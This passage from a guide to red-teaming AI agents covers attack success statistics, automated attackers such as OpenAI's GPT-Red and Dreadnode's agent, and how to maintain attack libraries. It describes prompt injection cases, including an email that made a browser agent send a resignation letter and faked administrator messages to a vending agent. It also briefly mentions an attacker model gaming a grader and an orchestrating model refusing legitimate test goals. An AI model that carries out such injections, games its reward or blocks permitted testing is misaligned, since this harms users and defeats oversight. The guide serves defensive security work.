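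*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US institute CAISI, reports a test of five harmful tasks on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% on the first try to 80% after 25 tries. If every task had had a 57% chance on each try, success within 25 tries would have been almost certain, so some tasks evidently worked most of the time and others hardly ever.

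An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, and one whose emails alert the owner will do worse. The team should therefore run the repeated attack it is worried about, under the same limits the attacker would face.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 tries. Schwinn and colleagues found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that can sample up to 10,000 answers to one request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for false successes.

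### When every try fails

An attack that fails *n* times in a row may still have a success rate above zero. The usual upper bound is the success rate *p* at which *n* straight failures would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, so the bound is about 15% after 20 failures and 1% after 300. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, Kaur gives a bound of 0.57%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would still have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

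The bound assumes independent tries, but many test sets are variations on a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With ten prompts per template and *ρ* = 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%.

A hundred messages aren't independent tries if the tester adapts each one to the last answer, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one try. A failed campaign can still be good evidence that a system is acceptable if the same method usually breaks unsafe systems and seldom breaks acceptable ones. In one of her invented examples, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1). If the campaign instead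 breaks 85% of acceptable systems, the odds fall only by a factor of 1.5. Like a scan, a campaign therefore needs a control, such as a system with a known weakness.

### Why attacks need rerunning

A successful attack may have been lucky, as the failed reruns in the Arena suggest. Luck matters most when a tester picks the best of many versions. Suppose she tries 50 versions of an email 20 times each, and every version has a true success rate of 10%. There is about an 89% chance that at least one version will succeed five or more times, an apparent rate of at least 25%. After using these trials to choose a version, she should measure its success rate in new ones.

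Each rerun should produce a new answer, because judging the old one again would probably repeat the same mistake. A success that doesn't recur may still matter. If the log shows that the price list reached the outside server, the route exists, and the reruns only measure how reliably it works.

### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each study must measure its quantity accurately.

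One study they examine fails the first condition. It reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak and 31% for GCG, but the researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and used the most promising one, while generating only one with GCG. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per answer would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent answers.

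Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works alone. They sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't exactly comparable either, but a new jailbreak should at least beat repetition.

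The second condition can fail because of the requests. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. The condition can also fail because the judge makes different errors on different models. In one hypothetical example, attacks succeed half the time against two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, so the second system looks less safe although the two are equally vulnerable.

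### What a report of a rate must state

In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tries. Without those numbers, a reader can't calculate even the simplest margin of error. For the office assistant, a minimum report might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The release of 1 October, with its usual tools and filters |
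| Attacker | A stranger who can send email and hasn't seen the system prompt |
| Success | The price list reaches the simulated outside mail server |
| Judge | A program that checks the server; it caught 20 of 20 planted successes and raised no alarm in 50 runs without an attack |
| One try | One email to a freshly reset assistant |
| Choice of attacks | 12 emails written for this assistant, then measured in fresh trials |
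| Counts | 6 successes in 300 tries, 25 tries for each email |
| Grouping | All 6 successes came from one email |
| Uncertainty | 9% to 45% for that email; an upper bound of about 12% for each of the others |

If the judge is a model, the report should also give the model's version, its instructions and the score that counts as a success. The overall rate in this example is 2%, but an attacker who finds the one effective email would succeed with it about a quarter of the time.

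## Automated attackers and the work left to people

The red team in the last example wrote twelve emails by hand and found one that worked, but a program could have written and tried thousands. Vendors and researchers use "automated red teaming" for at least three kinds of program, which replace different amounts of human work.

A replay sends stored attacks again and records which still work. Promptfoo does this when it repeats a team's tests after each change to an application. An attack agent is a language model that chooses methods from a catalogue, runs them against a target and reports the results. A trained attacker is a model that has become better at inventing attacks through many rounds of training in which its developer rewarded successful ones. Against the office assistant, a replay would send last month's attack emails again. An attack agent might translate them into Polish because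 its catalogue includes translation. A trained attacker would test how the assistant responds and write an email to suit it.

Trained attackers and attack agents both send text that nobody has written before, since many of the catalogue methods an agent uses have a model rewrite each attempt. The difference is that an agent's model doesn't improve with more assignments unless somebody trains it on the results.

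Replaying stored attacks takes little effort, but it measures resistance only to those attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) reran human-written attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena on GPT-5.6. None worked, and the one apparent success was a grading mistake. The newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan also uses stored attacks, and some of them succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

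### An agent that runs known attacks

Dreadnode's attack agent takes a goal in ordinary language and chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 transformations and 130 ways of scoring. In the case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, one operator used it against Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, without writing any code. The 68 goals included getting the model to write ransomware or a biased job advertisement. The agent used three attack methods, both on their own and combined with four transformations. It carried out 674 attacks in about three hours and reported a success rate of 85%.

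That rate is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. The paper also sorts the same attacks into 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so Llama Scout gave at least some forbidden help in only 62% of them. That leaves 152 findings, the same number that the paper rates as low severity, which suggests that it counted 152 refusals as findings. Each attack was a search that averaged 11 or 12 trials, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a single message works. One model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

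Llama Scout was a year old when the paper appeared in May 2026. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that success against a mid-size open model is weak evidence about current leading systems. Llama Scout was evidently an easy target, since even attacks without any transformation reportedly succeeded 80% of the time.

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper, told Help Net Security that the model directing the work sometimes won't set up a legitimate test because it interprets the operator's goal as harmful. Leading models decline to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm, which is why Dreadnode used a Kimi model. A team that uses such an agent should list the goals the agent refused alongside those it tested, or readers may assume an untested subject is safe.

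All three authors work for Dreadnode, which has a commercial interest in the result. They say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, but they didn't time experts on the same task and acknowledge that they haven't formally compared its choice of methods with an expert's. The three hours covered only a small part of the catalogue. By their own account, a full assessment takes days.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), an earlier study that shares two of these authors, did compare people with programs, using records from Crucible, a collection of hacking challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and people who can write such programs may be better at the challenges anyway. Fully automated work also succeeded more often than a mixture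 of automated and manual work (76.9% against 63.1%). Human involvement may have lowered the success rate, or people may have stepped in when a challenge proved difficult.

### How OpenAI trains its attackers

An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-step method to prevent this. A language model first proposes many different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker is then rewarded both for achieving its goal and for differing from its earlier attempts. Loss of variety is still a problem, and Tava (2026) found in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* that variety can keep falling while the success rate rises.

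OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company later trained to target the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, see all of the browser agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before submitting it. This gave it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning. It found the email that made Atlas send a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says that the attacker also found strategies absent from its human red-team campaign, and that the company retrained the agent to resist the attacker's injections.

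GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, meaning that the attacker and several defender models trained against each other. According to Wallace and colleagues, each round goes roughly like this:

1. The training software picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could have put text, such as one of those results, and a goal, such as sending an access key to an outside address.
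3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it a limited number of times and submits a final version.
4. Programs and other models check whether the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
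7. The software adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

The defender has to complete its task because it could otherwise learn to resist injections by doing nothing. In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it trained against nine, it learned to look for each defender's weaknesses, and an attack that beat one didn't always beat the others.

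Each environment contains a small threat model. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not, for example, the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's last message and the original text where its attack will go. If it replaces a document with an image, the image must still contain the facts the defender needs for its task. Without these limits, GPT-Red could earn rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out.

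### What the tests measured

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a test against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for people. The 13% is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks, because Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average success rates. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded, because in the original contest that share was 35% even for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest of any model.

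In a second test, GPT-Red attacked the vending-machine agent from Andon Labs. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, three goals and a simulation to practise in. GPT-Red then achieved all three goals against the real machine: it lowered the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. It did this by inventing details that made its message seem to come from an administrator.

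In the third test, GPT-Red had to steal data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in ten scenarios. Codex was running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, rather than with people. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This figure covers one kind of attack, from the same attacker used in training, and harder tests gave higher rates. In the copied Arena, just under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that such a rate adds up over hundreds of attempts. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's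 strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement, but the 0.05% figure alone would make the model seem more resistant than these tests show.

Outsiders can't repeat these tests with GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it private to prevent criminals from using it. Outsiders can test GPT-5.6, as Anthropic and Gray Swan did with their benchmark. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising and that human expertise would still be very important.

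### Whether people still need to write attacks

A manager who reads "84% against 13%" may decide that the company no longer needs people who are good at writing prompts. That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

1. The people and the machine made a comparable effort.
2. A machine can supply the scenarios as well as the attacks.
3. The machine's goals cover the harms that the owner worries about.
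4. Its success carries over to systems it doesn't know.
5. It would also discover kinds of harm that nobody has described yet.

The effort was probably unequal, because GPT-Red's result counts the final attack it submitted after practising on the defender. If the human figure of 13% is an average over single attacks, at least one of thirteen independent attacks would succeed 84% of the time (1 − 0.87¹³), which matches GPT-Red's rate. Real attacks on one scenario aren't independent, so people might need many more than thirteen. Practice clearly helped GPT-5.5, which did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much better when it could try its attacks first. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran against published defences, people as a group beat the automated search.

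Defenders of automation reasonably reply that an owner wants to find flaws and has no reason to care whether the contest was fair. A machine can make hundreds of attempts overnight, and few companies would pay a person to do the same. Training also helped, because GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of practice queries.

The assumption about scenarios is weaker. People designed the Arena's scenarios, including where the attacker's text would go and which action counted as harm. For the office assistant, this means discovering that a calendar entry can carry data out of the company. OpenAI has automated part of this work by converting ordinary training tasks into attack environments, and Beutel and colleagues had a language model propose goals, given a couple of examples. But people still decided which parts of a task an outsider could control, so GPT-Red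 will never attack the calendar if they leave it out.

Software can easily check whether an attacker achieved a goal such as sending a key off the machine or deleting a folder. The payments fraud is harder to check for, because the assistant's summary was accurate but left out a warning. Rewards don't have to depend on simple checks, though. For jailbreaks, OpenAI has a model grade how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. A team could likewise reward an attacker whenever the summary omits the warning, but only after somebody has realised that the omission matters.

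The vending machine test is the best evidence that GPT-Red can attack an unfamiliar system. GPT-Red didn't know exactly how the real agent worked, but it could practise on a close copy. Outside attackers would normally lack such a copy, so the test is a poor guide to what they could do. This limitation matters much less to a company's own red team, which can build a copy of its own product. GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that need a conversation or an image. Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on these, so the weakness may not last.

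OpenAI's best example of GPT-Red discovering something new is an attack that its researchers hadn't seen before, which imitates the target model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues found a very similar attack at about the same time, though OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red found its version before Ye's team first wrote about theirs. The contestants studied by Dziemian and colleagues also used false reasoning in 13,878 attempts. Even if GPT-Red was first, it found a new way to cause harms that people had already chosen as goals, rather than a new harm. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. Dheekonda says much the same of his own product, and adds that skilled people are still better at attacks that depend on long planning or on deceiving someone in a particular context.

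Only a narrower conclusion than the manager's therefore follows: people no longer need to spend their days rewording an attack to find the version that works best on one model. OpenAI's researchers consider GPT-Red very good at this, and the company sometimes has it look for all the variations of an attack that a person invented. People still need to choose the targets and harms, invent attacks on features too new for any catalogue, and carry out deceptions that depend on knowing a particular organisation. Some of that work is prompt writing, though it may need fewer people. Other companies can't use GPT-Red, so most teams will have something closer to Dreadnode's agent, for which the evidence is weaker.

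Handing over the routine work also carries a risk. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation can limit the growth of human skill. A tester who has never worked out why a simple attack failed will find it harder to notice when the machine's results are wrong.

### Environments, rewards and results

Automation also creates work that may be new to a team of prompt writers. Someone has to build a copy of the system that can run thousands of trials, with realistic data and a clear limit on what the attacker may change. For the office assistant, the attacker might be allowed to write one incoming email but not to change the system prompt or the shared files. If the builder accidentally lets the attacker edit the price list, it will probably do so, and the results won't show what a stranger could do by email alone.

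A person also has to design the attacker's reward. Suppose the attacker earns a point whenever prices appear in an outgoing email. It could then earn the point without stealing anything, by putting invented prices in its own message and getting the assistant to quote them back. The designer can instead hide a random code in the real price list and reward the attacker only if that code leaves the company. The designer has to change the code before every trial, because the attacker may see it in the record of a practice run and copy it into the next email.

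OpenAI's attackers exploited a similar flaw. In one environment, the system prompt told the defender not to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, because the grading program would treat the Chinese characters as a violation. The defender would have lost the round for answering a reasonable request. Such a mistake can make the test worse, and if nobody corrects it, the defender may also learn to refuse to answer in Chinese, which would make the product worse.

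Finally, people have to check the results. In about three hours, Dreadnode's agent produced 232 findings that it rated critical. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need almost 39 hours to check them. Reviewers can save time by grouping findings that have the same cause, then rerunning a few from each group against the complete application. Help Net Security expects the valuable skill to shift from setting up attacks to deciding which findings are real risks in a particular product. A model that writes phishing emails on request may be a serious finding for a public chatbot but a minor one for an internal tool that only sorts invoices.

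## Building and maintaining an attack library

An attack library is a maintained collection of attacks, with the information a team needs to rerun, judge and retire each one. When a test ends, the red team has attacks that worked, attacks that failed and notes on both. If these stay in one tester's folder, the next tester has to start from nothing, and nobody notices when an old flaw comes back.

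EchoLeak, the attack that leaked company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an attack library differs from three similar collections. A vulnerability database lists EchoLeak as a flaw in one product (CVE-2025-32711). A threat catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS covers the general method, indirect prompt injection, but doesn't include an email to send. A benchmark might include a similar email addressed to a simulated mailbox, and its makers keep the email unchanged so that results from different models stay comparable. A company's attack library would contain an email that the team can send to its own assistant, a way to tell whether data leaked, and the results for every release so far.

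A team can also freeze part of its library and use it as an in-house benchmark. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that detect prompt injection, has a "freeze manifest" that fixes how many examples come from each source. Without such a record, a falling success rate may only mean that somebody added weaker attacks.

Many people start from someone else's collection. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work with red-team datasets, of whom twelve had made their own and ten reused existing ones. Reusing a dataset saves work, but the team also adopts its makers' categories and idea of harm. Nineteen of the 22 worked only on single messages, so a borrowed collection may contain no attacks suited to an agent with memory. Most interviewees were doctoral students, and company red teams may work differently.

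### What goes into an entry

This invented entry uses the harmless "marigold" test, in which a supplier's document asks the office assistant to end its summary with that word:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A-017, version 3 |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection that presents an order as a formatting rule |
| Vector | Footer of a delivery notice in the shared folder |
| Preconditions | Suppliers can upload files; the search finds the notice; the file converter keeps footers |
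| Target and version | Office assistant, releases of 1 August, 1 September and 1 October |
| Judge | A rule that the summary must end with "marigold"; 0 of 20 summaries did so without the injection |
| Result history | August 14 of 20, September 13 of 20, October 0 of 20 |
| Source | Written by the team in July |
| Sensitivity | Low; all testers may read it |

Suppose the log shows that a new file converter drops footers, so the instruction never reached the model in the October test. The model may be as easy to steer as before, and the tester should move the line into the body of the notice and try again. Without the preconditions, she would probably have taken the October result for a repair and closed the entry.

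The team should also store the attack's wording separately from the action it requests. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) splits each attack, where the text allows, into a reusable template and a payload, the words that state what the attacker wants. The same template can then carry a harmless request, such as writing "marigold", in routine tests and a harmful one, such as sending out a price list, in a closed environment. The team should record results for the two versions separately, because a model that complies with the harmless request may still refuse the harmful one.

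Technique and vector are separate fields so that a team can reuse known techniques when a new vector appears. Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks only by how the text is constructed, and treat poisoned tool descriptions and poisoned memory as new channels for familiar constructions. When an assistant that reads email gains access to a calendar, the team can list every technique it has tried by email and try each one in a calendar invitation.

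### From a new attack to a usable entry

New attacks come from the team's own tests, incident reports, published research, automated attackers and competitions. When adding an attack, the team records its source and checks whether the source's licence permits the intended use. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into one corpus of 444,498 distinct attacks, using only datasets under the permissive MIT licence so that they could redistribute the result. They also kept the source of every record. A team that does the same can find the affected entries if a dataset later proves to contain errors.

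A second tester then reproduces the attack using only the entry. If she has to ask the first tester how he set up the mailbox, the entry is incomplete. An attack that works can still fail to reproduce by chance. If its true success rate is 10%, it has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.9²⁰), so after a failed reproduction the team should mark the entry as unconfirmed and try again before deleting it.

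The next problem is duplicates. Software can easily find exact copies, but identifying rewordings takes judgement. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for red-team datasets, they stopped after 100 results because many of the later datasets duplicated earlier ones. A team that downloads five collections may therefore get far fewer distinct attacks than the collections' combined size suggests.

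Labelling comes last, and one attack usually needs several labels. Lists such as ATLAS and OWASP's name techniques and risks but rarely describe how a text gets a model to comply. Damianakis and Psounis propose six classes for this, based on what the attacker manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easy it is to read on inspection, the reason to comply, the situation or role, or the form of the answer. A language model labelled thousands of their records and had to cite the words that justified each label, and people verified the labelling. A small team could also require labellers to cite those words, which makes wrong labels much quicker to spot.

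They derived these classes from how language models work and then compared them with the data. The Arena's organisers started from the data. They had a model describe the strategies in each submission, grouped the more than 150,000 descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. A list built from past attacks fits those attacks well, but it can't contain a technique that nobody tried. Sorting attacks into the six classes can show that a class has no examples. Damianakis and Psounis found that widely used agent benchmarks cover only part of the range of attacks, and that contestants who could adapt to a defence favoured kinds that are underrepresented in the benchmarks.

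Attacks also need version control. The open-source tools garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo have public repositories, where anyone can see when an attack changed and what it looked like before. A red team can keep its own library in a private repository and have a second person approve each change. It should record the version of any outside tool next to each result, because an updated tool may send different prompts under the same attack name.

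### How the Arena's organisers chose their attacks

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced far more material than anyone could maintain. Its organisers, Dziemian and colleagues, first removed exact duplicates with MD5, which computes a short fingerprint from a text. Identical texts have the same fingerprint, but adding even one comma changes it completely. They compared fingerprints only within the same model and scenario, so a text tried on two models counted twice. This was sensible because each attempt gives information about a different model.

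From the 8,648 successful attacks that remained, they sampled up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Many combinations had fewer, and some had none. The result was a benchmark of 2,679 attacks.

The limit of nine keeps attacks on easily beaten models from taking over the collection completely. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for roughly 19% of all successes but 13% of the benchmark (344 attacks), while Claude Opus 4.5's share rose from about 0.7% to 1.6% (44 attacks). Attacks on weak models still dominate, and the 44 against Opus hardly affect the average, so anyone who tests a strong model with this benchmark should report the results for those 44 separately.

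To find near-copies, the organisers used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. They linked any two successful attacks whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Attacks connected by a chain of links formed a group. The organisers kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios, which contained 63, 19, 18, 11 and 6 attacks.

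This method can put two different attacks in one group if a third resembles both. It can also separate attacks that use the same trick, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. An order to open a garage door and an order to forward an invoice may look unrelated even if both falsely claim that the user has already approved them. Damianakis and Psounis got better results by instructing the embedding model to represent how a text is constructed instead of what it asks for. Agreement with their labels was then about halfway between chance and a perfect match. That is good enough for suggesting groups to a reviewer, but too unreliable for deleting attacks automatically. The team should keep one attack from each group in the regular tests and store the others as variants for checking repairs.

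### Whether a larger library is better

A vendor may advertise that it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests asking how many of them were really the same attack. The question comes from an experiment in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that compared how useful different collections of attacks were for retraining a model.

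Two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful attacks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% and produced 7,132. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attack methods absent from the training. One method used prepared texts, and the other two searched for a working injection with up to about 250 attempts per task. The researchers reported each copy's worst result across the three methods. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the attacker in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), and the other copy did so in 11 (27.5%).

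They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy recorded correct behaviour. They also tested PIPETTE, their own attacker. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks an attacker could hijack in the worst case:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
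|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith had the larger collection on both models, and its attacks gave the worse result in three of the four rows. But in two of those rows the difference was only one or two tasks, and even a difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly chance. The training method mattered more than the choice between these two collections. With the same 7,132 attacks, 19 tasks were hijacked after reinforcement learning and 5 after supervised fine-tuning.

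PIPETTE, in the last column, collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and they gave the best result in every row, so size itself doesn't do harm. The experiment supports only the claim that the number of attacks is a poor guide to a collection's value for training. The researchers deliberately chose 40 vulnerable tasks, on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail.

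The researchers' explanation is that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few tricks. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could earn its reward for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead gives its attacker an extra reward for a successful attack that known techniques don't explain:

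extra reward = success × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

Each attack's success is scored as 1 or 0. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 0.1 if known techniques explain 90% of it, and 1 if they explain none of it. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. To estimate how much of an attack known techniques explain, one language model describes how each attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program reduces these descriptions to 32 basic techniques, and another model grades how fully those techniques account for a new attack. One technique is to pretend that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun.

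By this measure, RL-Hammer's collection on Qwen3-4B never covered more than about 20% of a set of unfamiliar attacks, while PIPETTE's reached about 60%. That fits the explanation, but the unfamiliar attacks all imitated the markers that separate messages in a chat, so a collection with many other techniques could also score badly. Nobody has compared the grading model with human judgement. He and colleagues also don't claim that low coverage is the only cause of the difference.

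### Counting techniques instead of texts

When a library is used for testing, extra copies of an attack don't weaken the model, but they make the average success rate misleading. Suppose a library has 600 attacks, of which 540 use one technique and the remaining 60 are split evenly among ten others. If every attack works 10% of the time, one run gives about 60 successes. The developer then blocks the common technique completely. The next run gives about 6 successes, and the overall rate falls from 10% to 1%, although the other ten techniques work as well as before.

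A formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species can expose this problem. If *p* is each technique's share of the library, then:

effective number of techniques = 1 / (sum of *p*²)

Here one technique has a 90% share and ten others have 1% each, so the result is 1 / (0.81 + 0.001), or about 1.2. A library of 60 attacks, with five for each of twelve techniques, would score 12. The score is only meaningful if the attacks are labelled correctly, and it gives every technique equal weight, although techniques are seldom equally important.

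A table with techniques as rows and entry points as columns is useful for planning. Each cell holds the number of distinct attacks, the latest success rate and the date of the last test. An empty cell may mean that the combination makes no sense, such as hiding white text in a spoken message, or that nobody has thought of it. The team should note which, and fill the meaningful gaps in order of their priority in the threat model. If the greatest danger to an AI office assistant is email from strangers, a fifth technique for email may be more useful than a first one for a document that only the director can edit.

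### Decay, repair and retirement

Attacks become less effective as developers train models against them. OpenAI reports that direct injections with fake reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. An early version of the attacker GPT-Red had found these attacks, and OpenAI used such attackers in training each new model, so the drop may partly reflect the newer model's familiarity with this technique. A red team that relied on these attacks would see a large improvement without learning how the model handles a new attack.

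An attack that still works 8% of the time remains usable, because someone who can make 20 independent tries has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92²⁰). An entry's status in the library should therefore depend on how many tries the attacker in the threat model can make.

The team should rerun the library at each release and whenever someone changes the system prompt, a filter or a tool. After a repair, rerunning the original attack shows only whether the developer has blocked that text, so the team should also run its stored variants and write a few new ones with the same technique. The library needs ordinary tasks too, because a model can pass more security tests by giving up on tasks, which makes it much less useful. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning cut Llama-8B's success at ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%.

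The team can retire an attack when testing it regularly no longer yields useful information. The attack may have failed in 300 fresh tries, which puts its success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, or its entry point may no longer exist. The team then excludes it from the main success rate, because including a growing number of harmless old attacks would make the system look steadily safer. The entry should stay in the library, with the reason for retirement and the date.

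Retired attacks are still useful as regression tests, which check whether a change has brought back an old fault. An attack may start working again after a company switches to a smaller model without the same safety training, or after a developer removes a filter that blocked too many invoices. Five tries of each retired attack will often be enough. If an attack now succeeds 30% of the time, five tries have an 83% chance of catching it (1 − 0.7⁵). If it succeeds 5% of the time, the chance is only 23%, so five failed tries don't rule out a low success rate. An attack that succeeds again goes back into the regular tests.

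### Attacks that developers must not train on

A private holdout set consists of attacks that the team keeps away from anyone who trains or adjusts the system. Once a developer has used an attack to improve a filter, a good result on that attack may only show that the filter has learned that specific example. This contamination can also happen by accident, because model developers collect large amounts of text from the web, including published attacks.

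A random split doesn't prevent leakage between the training data and the holdout. If the library contained the Arena's 63 near-identical attacks and the team held back a random fifth of them, about 13 would be in the holdout and 50 in the training data. The filter could then recognise the 13 from their copies. *PIDS-Bench* filters out exact and near duplicates to reduce this leakage. Holding back whole groups of related attacks is safer, and the strictest test holds back every attack that uses a particular technique. He and colleagues came close to that by training on one set of tasks and testing on another, with attack methods that hadn't appeared in training. But the two sets share some tools and some goals, such as sending money to the attacker, so the separation isn't complete.

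A holdout set becomes less useful each time a developer learns which of its attacks succeeded and fixes those flaws, because the set is then a little more like training data. The red team can delay this by reporting only the technique and the overall success rate at first. If the developer needs the exact text to find a fault, as sometimes happens, the team should release the attack, move it to the ordinary library and write a replacement. The team should also check its contract before sending holdout attacks to a hosted model, since the provider may store the text and learn from it.

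A tester can check for contamination by writing new attacks that use the same techniques as the old ones and comparing the results. If the old attacks succeed in 0 of 200 tries and the new ones in 15 of 200, the model has probably learned to recognise the old wording. If both sets fail equally often, that explanation is less likely.

The Arena's benchmark has this problem because participating developers received the successful attacks on their own models. They needed these to improve the models, but a later model may have trained on the same texts, which would make its score on them hard to interpret. OpenAI took part, so the complete failure of the Arena's human attacks against GPT-5.6 may be weaker evidence that the model resists new attacks than it seems.

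### Competitions as a supply of new attacks

Recurring competitions supply new attacks to replace those that no longer work. The security company Gray Swan has run them since September 2024. In a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). Prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Few companies could get attacks from their own staff for so little, although the figure excludes the cost of running the contest, and many of the 62,000 successful attacks are probably variations on one another.

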